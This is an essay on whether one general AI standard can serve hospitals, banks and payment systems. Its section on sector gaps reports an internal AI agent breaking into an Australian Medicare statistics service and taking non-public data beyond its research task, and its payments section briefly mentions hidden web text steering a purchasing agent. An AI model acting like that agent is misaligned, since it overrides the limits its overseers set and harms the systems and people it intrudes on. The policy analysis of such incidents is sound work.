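### Shared vocabulary and test methods

Banks usually use "validation" to mean that people independent of the developers have tested a model, while device makers use it to mean evidence that a product meets its users' needs. A vendor that promises a "validated" model to both may be promising two different things, and a standard with fixed definitions would expose the difference before anyone signs a contract.

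The US Treasury tried to set such definitions for finance in February 2026, when it released an AI Lexicon alongside the financial sector's AI framework. The aim was to help legal, technical and business staff understand one another, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. The lexicon is not binding, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), and it covers only one sector. Its effect on communication has not yet been measured.

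The large number of AI standards is an argument for choosing one. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed 517 entries in a database run by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, some of them successive versions of the same document. Schiff argues that overlapping standards leave firms unsure which are authoritative and can paralyse their decisions. The count doesn't measure how many firms are paralysed, and Schiff accepts that some variety helps standards fit particular sectors.

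Common test methods would be useful even if sectors disagreed about what counts as a pass. A hospital and a bank could both receive results from the same robustness test, and each could set its own limit. International documents on robustness and bias already come close to this. They raise expectations about performance but, as Schiff notes, often set no numerical thresholds. However, Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, expect AI test methods to be highly specific to each application, because a self-driving car needs very different tests from a diagnostic tool. If so, much of the testing would fall among each sector's own 20 requirements, and the common 40 would be mostly about process.

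### Pooled expertise and fewer gaps

Few regulators can afford many AI specialists. Mueller and Yoo cite private-sector salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs. If health, banking and payments authorities all use one standard, they can train their assessors on the same text, share guidance and learn from one another's cases. Small firms benefit too, since they are the least able to work out good practice themselves.

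The argument that a shared standard saves effort is plausible but nearly untested. The four agencies GAO reviewed drew on one catalogue for years without pooling their assessments, so a shared text does not lead to shared work unless someone organises it. Mueller and Yoo add that AI expertise is often specific to one field, so a few generalists could not serve every regulator. The EU's single assessment for medical devices is more promising, but the AI Act's duties for those products do not apply yet, so nobody knows whether it saves effort.

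Separate rules also leave gaps, and GAO's evidence for this is more direct. In 141 cases, an agency adopted a control from the NIST catalogue but left out part of what the guidance called for. The FBI, for instance, required states to keep individual training records but did not say for how long. Of the four agencies, only the health insurance agency required states to scan their networks at least weekly for unauthorised equipment. Adopting one completed text would have avoided such omissions, although some may have been sensible for a particular kind of data.

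A standard cannot close a gap in the law that refers to it. A general AI standard would apply to fraud screens in the EU, or to generative AI in American banks, only if lawmakers or supervisors also referred to it in those areas.

### Easier trade across borders

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents more than 45 million companies in over 170 countries, argues in its policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) that national or regional technical requirements raise compliance costs, slow the adoption of AI and make it harder for firms to work across borders. The ICC wants governments to cite published international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 in laws and public contracts, and to consider treating conformity with a standard as enough to meet a legal requirement. It also says regional standards should be identical to international ones wherever possible. By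 that measure, the EU's decision to commission its own AI standards causes fragmentation, even though it gives 27 countries one text.

The paper gives no figures for the costs it describes. The chamber represents firms that would pay those costs and often help write the standards, and it asks governments to favour industry-led standards over strictly national or regional rules. It concedes that standards are "not a substitute for the role of governments", that they can reflect the needs of developers rather than regulators, and that standards bodies often move more slowly than AI develops.

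The FDA's estimate gives the trade argument some numerical support, because most of the establishments the agency expects to save money are foreign ones that sell to the United States. The argument is weaker for AI than for the internet, which cannot work unless everyone uses the same protocols. As Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, a vendor can build an AI system to meet one country's rules without affecting systems elsewhere. The vendor gains from a global standard because it can build and document one system instead of several.

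### Standards as the second-best choice

In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Mueller and Yoo make the fullest academic case for governing AI through standards. Ideal rules for AI would be democratically accountable, expert, specific, quick to change and cheap to enforce. No institution can achieve all of these aims at once because they conflict. Public accountability takes time, for example, and the people who know most about the technology often have a commercial interest in it. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with government regulation as it works in practice, and conclude that standards are the best of the "second-best" options.

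| Area | Case against traditional regulation | Weakness of standards | Mueller and Yoo's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rules are chosen | A regulator's mistake binds every firm, but firms can abandon a poor voluntary standard | Firms may ignore standards or pick weak ones | Firms still fear new regulation, lawsuits and public criticism |
| Who takes part | Agencies cannot match the expertise spread across industry | Large firms may dominate the drafting | Firms have competing interests, and standards bodies can change their voting rules and support poorer participants |
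| Speed | Rulemaking can take years | A hasty standard may be untested or lack legitimacy | Standards bodies should wait for methods that work in practice |
| Reach | National law generally stops at the border, and treaty talks stall | Governments compete to influence the drafting | Governments should have only an advisory role |

Much of their evidence comes from the history of computing. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the main wireless link between devices and local networks, but users and manufacturers chose Wi-Fi. The Clipper Chip, the US government's design for an encryption chip that police could unlock, had serious flaws and failed within a few years. EU lawmakers had to rework their draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, because they had assumed each AI system would have one purpose.

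These examples show that governments can choose technology badly, but they are weaker evidence of whether firms would adopt demanding AI standards by themselves. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to agree on Wi-Fi, since a device that cannot connect to others is hard to sell. Mueller and Yoo concede that a standard against algorithmic bias may bring a firm no immediate profit. They also have doubts about the bodies now writing AI standards. ISO and IEC, whose standards the chamber recommends, admit experts only through national organisations and charge 199 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001.

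Their argument also supports voluntary standards much better than compulsory ones. They think AI systems vary too much for one approach to suit them all, and they would let developers in each sector decide whether to use a general standard or write their own. A law that makes a standard binding, as the hospital's rule does in the example, removes that choice and forces firms to keep following the text after someone finds a better method. A presumption of conformity gives firms more freedom, and the Texas law gives them still more because it accepts any recognised framework. But if hospitals, banks and payment firms each choose a different standard, the vendor again faces about 180 checks.

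## What does a general AI standard miss in hospitals, banks and payment systems?

The vendor in the example can document its model once, but the model's mistakes will affect its three buyers differently. A general AI standard can require the vendor to test the model, record the results and decide how much error is acceptable, but it can't set that level itself because the right level depends on how common the target is in each setting and how much harm each kind of mistake does there.

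### One classifier in three settings

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no alarm is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. Suppose the vendor's model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in all three settings. Prevalence, the share of real cases among everything the model scores, still varies. In this illustration, 2% of emergency patients are dangerously ill, 10% of loan applicants would default and 0.1% of payments are fraudulent.

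| Use, per 10,000 cases | Real cases | Flagged correctly | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 200 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Loan default | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| Payment fraud | 10 | 9 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

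The share of triage alarms that are correct is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. The false-alarm rate is 5% in every row, but in payments it applies to 9,990 honest transactions for every ten frauds.

No single limit would suit all three uses. If Standard G required at least half of all alarms to be right, the credit model would pass and the other two would fail. The hospital could pass by raising the score that triggers an alarm, but it would then miss more sick patients. If the standard instead capped missed cases at 10%, all three would pass, including a fraud screen whose alarms are wrong 98 times out of 100.

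The consequences of errors also differ between sectors. A missed patient may die, while a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes, so 490 false alarms may be acceptable for finding 180 patients. In payments, suppose the average fraud is £50 and each wrongly blocked payment costs the firm £5 in lost fees and goodwill. Blocking every flagged payment would then save £450 and cost about £2,500. A bank counts its own losses on bad loans but not what a refused applicant loses. Whether to count the applicant's loss is a policy decision, and a committee writing for all AI systems has neither the information nor the mandate to make it.

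Bisconti and Galisai likewise write that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people, software and organisation, so a reliable model is not necessarily safe. Failures in each sector suggest that Dobbe is right, and if so, even an error limit set for one sector covers only part of the problem.

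### Hospitals

A medical model that performs well where its developers built it may do worse at another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

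Models trained at either the NIH or Mount Sinai did worse at the other site than on new images from their own, although both did roughly as well in Indiana as at their own site. A model trained on images from both sites scored 0.931 on new images from those sites but only 0.815 in Indiana.

Much of the drop in performance came from the model using the hospital where an image was taken as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH's, and a neural network could tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers resampled the training images so that both sites had the same rate of pneumonia, the model performed consistently in Indiana.

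Models have improved a great deal since 2018, but those that read medical scans still often do worse at hospitals that did not supply their training data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 81% did worse on outside data. About a quarter lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vendor could satisfy a general requirement to test before release by reporting only the score on its own test data. Only a rule written for hospitals would be likely to require a new test at each one.

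Staff can also undo the benefits of a good model or worsen the effects of a poor one. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a warning tool made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. Across 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital system, the tool raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff who see so many false alarms may begin to ignore the true ones. Epic later revised the tool and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

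People can also trust an AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly. The effect may be smaller in a clinic where readers have the patient's history and colleagues to ask.

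A general standard would probably use one clause on human oversight to cover both hospital staff who ignore a model's alerts and those who defer to the model. But the remedies conflict. Staff who ignore alerts need fewer and better ones, while staff who defer to the model may need to record their own judgement before they see its answer.

### Banks

Banks must avoid unlawful discrimination, and a general standard can require them to test for bias. But there are several ways to measure bias, and the same model can pass on one and fail on another.

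Suppose a bank applies the vendor's classifier to two groups of 10,000 loan applicants, with default rates of 5% and 15%. The classifier has the same error rates in both groups, so it passes a test of equal error rates. It approves about 91% of the first group and 82% of the second. The second approval rate is 91% of the first, so the classifier would also pass the four-fifths rule if lenders used it. But 51% of the refused applicants in the first group would have repaid their loans, compared with 24% in the second. By that measure, the bank treats the first group much worse.

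*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves that if two groups have different underlying rates of the predicted outcome, an imperfect classifier cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable alarms for the two groups. Better engineering cannot fully remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters, and the right choice for loans may differ from the one for triage.

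Lenders must also explain refusals to applicants. The American rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will give people a right to a meaningful explanation of many decisions made with high-risk AI. A general standard's transparency clauses mainly help the bank understand the vendor's product, and they don't produce a reason that an applicant can understand, contest or act on. Finding such a reason is hard when a model combines hundreds of related variables, because different methods of identifying which ones lowered a score can give different results.

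Monitoring an AI system after release is also weaker in lending than in hospitals. A hospital that sends a sick patient away often learns of the mistake when the patient comes back. A bank sees which of its borrowers default, but it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even if it follows every monitoring clause in a general standard, its records will show the bad loans it made but not the good loans it refused.

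Lending has another failure that no single bank can see. A creditworthy applicant has a 5% chance of a wrong refusal from the vendor's model. If three lenders used three unrelated models, the chance that all three would wrongly refuse the same person would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three use the vendor's model with the same data, the chance is one in 20. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because their models draw on similar credit records. Each bank's tests would show an ordinary 5% error rate, and an auditor who checked one firm at a time would find nothing wrong. (Flaws in a standard itself can spread across sectors too, which is a separate problem.)

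### Payment systems

Fraud is rare, so a fraud screen's most common failure is blocking honest customers. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, the vendor's model would have to cut false alarms from 5% of honest payments to 0.09% (a specificity of 99.91%) for half of its alarms to be right. The EU's limits on card fraud do not push firms to do this, because they apply only to the fraud that gets through, not to the honest payments that firms block.

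A clinician can look at a triage score before acting on it, but an analyst has no time to review an instant payment. In the EU, an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour, and a thief can move the money on at once. Payment law therefore uses its own controls. Banks in the euro area must compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer approves a transfer. Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to hold a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. British rules also require them to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, with the cost split between the sending and receiving firms.

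AI agents that buy things for their users can fail in ways that older fraud rules did not anticipate. In conventional fraud, a thief pretends to be the customer. An agent has the customer's real permission, but it may misread an instruction and order the wrong goods, or hidden text on a web page may steer it into paying a criminal. An identity check would pass in both cases. Fraud screens may also misclassify legitimate purchases by agents, because agents click and type very differently from the human customers in the screens' training data.

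In September 2025, Google and more than 60 other organisations announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which sets controls for purchases made by AI agents. Users sign a digital record of what they have authorised, such as a type of product and a maximum price, and the merchant and the bank can check the purchase against it. A general standard could require a firm to log what an agent did, but the useful log in payments is a specific one that everyone in the transaction can verify.

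### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's experiments with AI prescribing show how specific a sector control can be. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for one company for a limited time. To do so, it has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health to let its AI write first-time prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the pilot has three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

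The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from launch. It incorporates the company's own safety protocol as a schedule, so a breach of the protocol is a breach of the agreement. The company cannot use the relief for anything outside its proposal, and changes need written approval signed by all parties. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. For data security, the agreement relies partly on "general cybersecurity best practices", an area where a shared standard works well.

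Other Utah pilots have different review requirements. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a plan for clinicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI approves later ones in that class alone. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the system may not handle controlled substances and must pass complex cases to a physician. For a pilot with Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets review drop to monthly random samples only after physicians agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

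The more prescriptions physicians check at each stage, the rarer the errors they can detect. If they find no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 250 renewals without an error, that upper limit falls to about 1.2%. Those rates may be tolerable for an acne cream but not for a blood thinner. A general standard can require human oversight and monitoring, but the right number of supervised patients depends on the drug.

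The pilots have not yet shown that staged review works. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot still in its first phase, with no firm conclusions. Physician agreement is also an imperfect test of accuracy, since the mammography experiment suggests that physicians may agree with a wrong suggestion. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous.

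### When sector rules miss the AI

Sector rules have gaps too, because lawmakers wrote most of them before AI systems could cause the harm in question. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries that host no leading AI developer, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They argue that an enforceable reporting duty needs someone to report to, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three of the 27 provisions they found on reporting serious incidents set both a deadline and a consequence, and ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own.

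Eight of the provisions send AI incidents through existing channels for reporting financial crime, cyberattacks, data breaches or online safety problems. Regulators have good reasons to do this, since they already have powers over the firms and the firms know whom to call. But these channels still require reports only of the kinds of events they were built for. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious transaction may not have to be reported to anyone, however serious.

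Regulators can adapt existing reporting rules to cover AI, as Israel and India have done. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. India requires firms to report AI-assisted exploitation to its cyber agency within six hours.

Schwab and colleagues also found strengths in sector rules. Guidance from a financial regulator can change a firm's behaviour without new legislation, because the firm expects its supervisor to ask about it. But every enforceable sector provision in the study applied to systems already running inside a supervised organisation, and none covered the developer's model. The study is a working draft and leaves out the United States and China. It covers only rules that deal with general-purpose AI, so it offers little evidence on how well ordinary credit or device law handles simpler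 models.

The June 2026 breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is an example of the gap. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from emails and texts that the government released. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of the service's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

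OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

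According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same. Australia's data breach law requires a report only when someone gains access to personal information, or loses it, in a way likely to cause serious harm. The duty also falls on the organisation that holds the information, which here was the victim. On the known facts, the law would not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Health regulation did not apply either, because the agent was not a medical device and no hospital was using it.

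This is a good argument for some general rules. A duty on AI developers would have covered the agent whichever sector it entered. But that duty would still have needed a deadline, which a requirement to have an incident procedure would not set. Even the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report incidents "without undue delay", does not itself set a fixed number of days.

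In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not "rapidly" reporting cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. These ask officials to consider reporting deadlines but do not set any, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

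### Can sector profiles fill the gap?

Bisconti and Galisai propose a second layer, the sector profile, which adds a sector's own limits to the general standard's tests. Their triage profile would require a minimum sensitivity and specificity across a stated range of prevalence, and would require the model's confidence estimates to stay accurate across specified demographic groups.

A triage profile could deal with the problem of prevalence directly, for example by requiring at least one in five alarms to be right. The vendor's model would then fail at a hospital where 1% of patients are dangerously ill, because only 15% of its alarms would be right. It would pass at a hospital where 5% are dangerously ill, because 49% would be right. The vendor would have to adjust the model for the first hospital or tell that hospital not to buy it. A profile could also cover more than the model, such as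 by limiting the number of alerts per nurse, which would partly meet Dobbe's objection.

The approach depends on who writes the profiles. Standards committees could write them, but large companies do most of the work on those committees. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, add that the standards bodies' guidelines confine questions of fundamental rights to technical reports that set no requirements. That would seriously limit a credit profile, because the hardest question in writing one is which kind of equality to choose.

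An industry can write its own profile, as American finance has done, but a group of lenders has little reason to set a maximum error rate that protects applicants at the lenders' expense.

Professional bodies know the risks best, but they may not be consulted. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had approved the Doctronic pilot without consulting it, and urged an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that practising specialists had reviewed the plan, that a physician was still checking every renewal and that the board's role was advisory, but it invited the board to help review the pilot's data and future proposals. Both sides agreed that a control needs medical expertise, but they disagreed about who should provide it.

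Profiles will also arrive late. A profile can't set limits for a test until someone has defined the test, and the first of the EU's general AI standards took about three years to gain legal effect. The EU's planned joint standards might serve as profiles for medical devices, but they have no delivery date. Utah moved faster by writing controls for one company at a time, and financial supervisors can move faster by writing to firms they already oversee, but neither method produces limits that apply to everybody.

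A single health profile could not set limits for triage, sepsis alerts and acne prescriptions together, so the number of profiles would grow with the number of uses. Each new profile would reduce the savings that made a shared standard attractive.

Two layers of rules also need coordinated enforcement. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector's authority and the digital authority may each assume the other is responsible for a particular control, and they recommend joint training and cooperation. Lewis and colleagues counted ten Irish agencies and departments supervising products under the 20 product laws then in the AI Act's Annex I, along with nine bodies that protect fundamental rights.

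Profiles help least if the law cites only the general standard. Suppose good profiles exist for all three of the vendor's markets, but the rules mention only Standard G. A supervisor who challenges the bank's model then has to prove that its errors are excessive without a legally recognised limit to cite. A payment firm that buys a better screen to meet the fraud profile gets no more legal protection than one that keeps the vendor's screen.

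The EU's system has a partial safeguard, because a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the finished accuracy standard only requires providers to choose and justify their own level, a provider that does so could claim the presumption, and the authority would then have to show that the level was inappropriate. If the standard clearly requires the sector to set the level, the provider would have no presumption on that point until a sector profile existed.

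Other laws limit the damage. Whatever a general AI standard requires, a triage aid sold as a medical device still needs clinical evidence, and a lender still has to give reasons for refusing credit. Citing only the general standard therefore does the most harm where the citation replaces such sector rules or shields a firm from them. Lawmakers could protect only firms that also meet a named profile, but payment firms would then have no protection until someone wrote a profile for fraud screening.

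## How can one flaw in a shared standard spread across sectors?

Sector profiles can add what one industry needs, but they all build on a common text, so an omission in that text affects every industry that uses it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, because one cause makes several safeguards fail together.

The standard example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which started when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks ignited the foam around a bundle of cables. Reactors have several emergency cooling systems in case one fails. At Browns Ferry the cables for those systems ran close together, so the fire disabled all the systems at one reactor. Operators kept the core cool with pumps outside the emergency systems.

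### From one omission to three failures

Suppose the vendor builds its model on a component rented from a larger AI company. Standard G requires the vendor to review every significant change, but its drafters had in mind changes the vendor makes itself and wrote no clause about changes by a supplier.

The supplier updates the component, and the model begins to give some risky cases low scores, although the vendor has not broken any clause of the standard. The hospital's triage aid ranks some very sick patients below healthier ones, the bank lends to people who will not repay, and the fraud screen lets thefts through.

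The compliance checks repeat the omission because the assessors work from the standard's text. The hospital's assessor, the bank's supervisor and the payment firm's auditor all ask for the vendor's change log. They receive an accurate log with no entry for that night, and none of them asks about suppliers.

Regulators may then take a long time to notice the flaw. The health regulator sees a few more deaths among people who were already ill. The bank supervisor sees nothing until the loans go bad a year or two later, and the payments regulator sees a rise in fraud, which has many possible causes. If the three compare findings, each learns that the model has also passed in the other two sectors.

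Comparing assessment reports across sectors is worth much less than it seems if they all use the same checklist. Suppose one model in five has a serious defect, a checklist misses it one time in ten, and sound models always pass. After clean reports from three independent checklists, the chance of a defect is about one in 4,000. After three clean reports from the same checklist, it is still about one in 41, the same as after a single report, because the checklist misses the same defects each time. A regulator who treats those three reports as independent underestimates the chance of a defect nearly a hundredfold.

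### The expected loss

The same arithmetic applies to the standards themselves. Suppose three sectors each have their own standard, and each standard independently has a 10% chance of missing a particular hazard. A failure in one sector causes a loss of 1 unit, failures in two cause a loss of 2, and failures in all three cause a loss of 10.

| Standards that miss the hazard | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
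|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.243 | 1 | 0.243 |
| Two | 0.027 | 2 | 0.054 |
| All three | 0.001 | 10 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.307 |

A single shared standard with the same 10% miss rate fails in all three sectors or in none, so its expected loss is 0.1 times the joint-failure loss of 10, or 1.0. Either arrangement exposes 0.3 sectors on average, so the shared standard is worse only because a joint failure causes a larger loss than three separate failures. To match the expected loss of separate standards, the shared standard must cut its miss rate to 0.0307, or about 3%.

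A joint failure could do more harm than three separate failures combined. The vendor and its assessors would have to repair every system at once, no sector would have a working alternative for the others to copy, and the harm would probably continue for longer before anyone understood it. But one patch might fix all three systems. The figure of 10 for the harm from a joint failure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If that harm is J, the break-even miss rate is 0.001 + 0.297 ÷ J.

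| Cost of a joint failure | Miss rate at which the shared standard breaks even |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 1.6% |

The comparison also assumes that the separate standards miss things independently. Three committees that read the same research and consult the same companies will tend to overlook the same things. If half of each standard's misses came from a blind spot common to all three committees, the expected loss from separate standards would rise to about 0.65, and the shared standard would break even at a miss rate of 6.5%.

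In the vendor example, however, one sector's rule could protect all three buyers because they use the same model. If the bank's rule had included a clause on suppliers, the vendor would have learned about the update and could have fixed the model for the hospital and the payment firm as well. Harm would then occur only when all three rules missed the hazard, and the expected loss from separate standards would fall to 0.01.

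### Credit ratings before 2008

For decades before the 2008 crisis, American banking, insurance and securities regulators all relied on credit ratings, which are private agencies' grades for how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936 federal bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators later tied insurers' capital requirements to the ratings of the bonds they held. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and in 1991 it largely confined money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts, to short-term debt with top ratings.

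Bank regulators extended the system in 2001 to securities that draw their income from pools of loans. A bank generally needed at least $4 of capital for every $100 of home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities rated AAA or AA. This gave banks a reason to buy whatever the agencies rated highly.

The agencies' models gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. When prices fell, the ratings failed together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Banks, securities firms and insurers took losses on these securities at about the same time.

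Supervisors had little independent warning because they all relied on the same credit ratings. A bank examiner who saw a portfolio of triple-A securities judged that the bank had enough capital, and an insurance regulator who looked at the same securities reached the same conclusion about the insurer. The three large rating agencies did not provide independent opinions either. They used similar data and assumptions, and issuers paid for the ratings and could choose which agencies to hire.

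Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to review its rules for reliance on credit ratings and replace those ratings with its own measure of creditworthiness. The agencies had a year to complete the review, but the changes took much longer. A 2012 rule requires national banks to judge for themselves whether an issuer has adequate capacity to pay. The SEC removed ratings from its money market rule in 2015 and from its rules on trading around securities offerings only in 2023.

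Section 939A doesn't bind the states, but their insurance regulators had already stopped relying on ratings to set capital for home mortgage securities in 2009, when they hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses instead. They continued to use ratings for many other bonds. Congress did not reject the idea of a common measure, since Section 939A directs federal agencies to seek uniform standards of creditworthiness "to the extent feasible".

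The precedent is imperfect because a rating assesses one security, whereas a general AI standard covers how firms manage many systems. Investors also trusted ratings where no law required it, so the legal references worsened the damage but were not its only cause. Still, the regulators who relied on ratings were in much the same position as the vendor's three regulators, who would all accept one document as proof that a system is sound.

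### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Patient records, bank transfers and online card payments usually travel over connections that use the same few encryption algorithms. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say in their joint statement that the weaknesses come from the underlying mathematics and have always existed (Anthropic, 2026). Careful programming would therefore not have removed them, and an ordinary security audit was unlikely to find them.

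Health and payment rules call for encryption but leave the choice of algorithm to others. The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has long treated encryption as "addressable", meaning that a hospital must use it where that is reasonable or document why it chose something else. The rule doesn't specify an algorithm, but guidance from the US health department refers to particular NIST documents. An organisation that had encrypted stolen records in line with those documents doesn't have to report the breach.

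PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires "strong cryptography" for card numbers sent over public networks. Its glossary defines this as accepted algorithms with an effective key strength of at least 112 bits. NIST estimates that RSA, a widely used algorithm, just meets that minimum with 2,048-bit keys. The EU's payment rules require "strong and widely recognised" encryption techniques.

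These rules have different authors, but they all rely on one technical source and lead firms to much the same algorithms, so having separate rules doesn't protect against a flaw in that source. If one of the algorithms failed, a thief might be able to read a hospital's stolen records while the hospital argued that the guidance still excused it from telling patients. A shop could lose card numbers and still meet the glossary's definition of strong cryptography.

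The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether any of these rules covers one. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. They urge a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace public-key algorithms such as RSA and elliptic-curve methods but not the ciphers that encrypt most stored data. This suggests a problem in the public-key algorithms, though the companies have not confirmed it.

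Official accounts of the severity also differed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a joint statement finding no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse was coming. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

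Secrecy is reasonable here because publication could help attackers before anyone had time to switch, but it makes a coordinated repair harder. Since March 2025, PCI DSS has required firms to keep an inventory of the cryptography they use, watch for signs that it is weakening and plan a response. A firm that does all of this may still not know which item on its inventory to replace first.

The case also shows how a standards body can prepare for a flaw that affects every user of a standard at once. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so replacements existed before the warning. In 2025 it chose a backup for its main key-exchange method because the backup uses different mathematics. AI standards have no comparable backup. For the quality management duty in the AI Act, the EU has cited only EN 18286, and the Commission has ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the nearest alternative.

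### One committee as a point of influence

A flaw in a standard can be deliberate. A company that wants a weaker clause in a shared AI standard has to persuade one set of drafters, instead of the three it would face if hospitals, banks and payment firms each had their own standard. For the European standards that support the AI Act, the drafters are on JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC.

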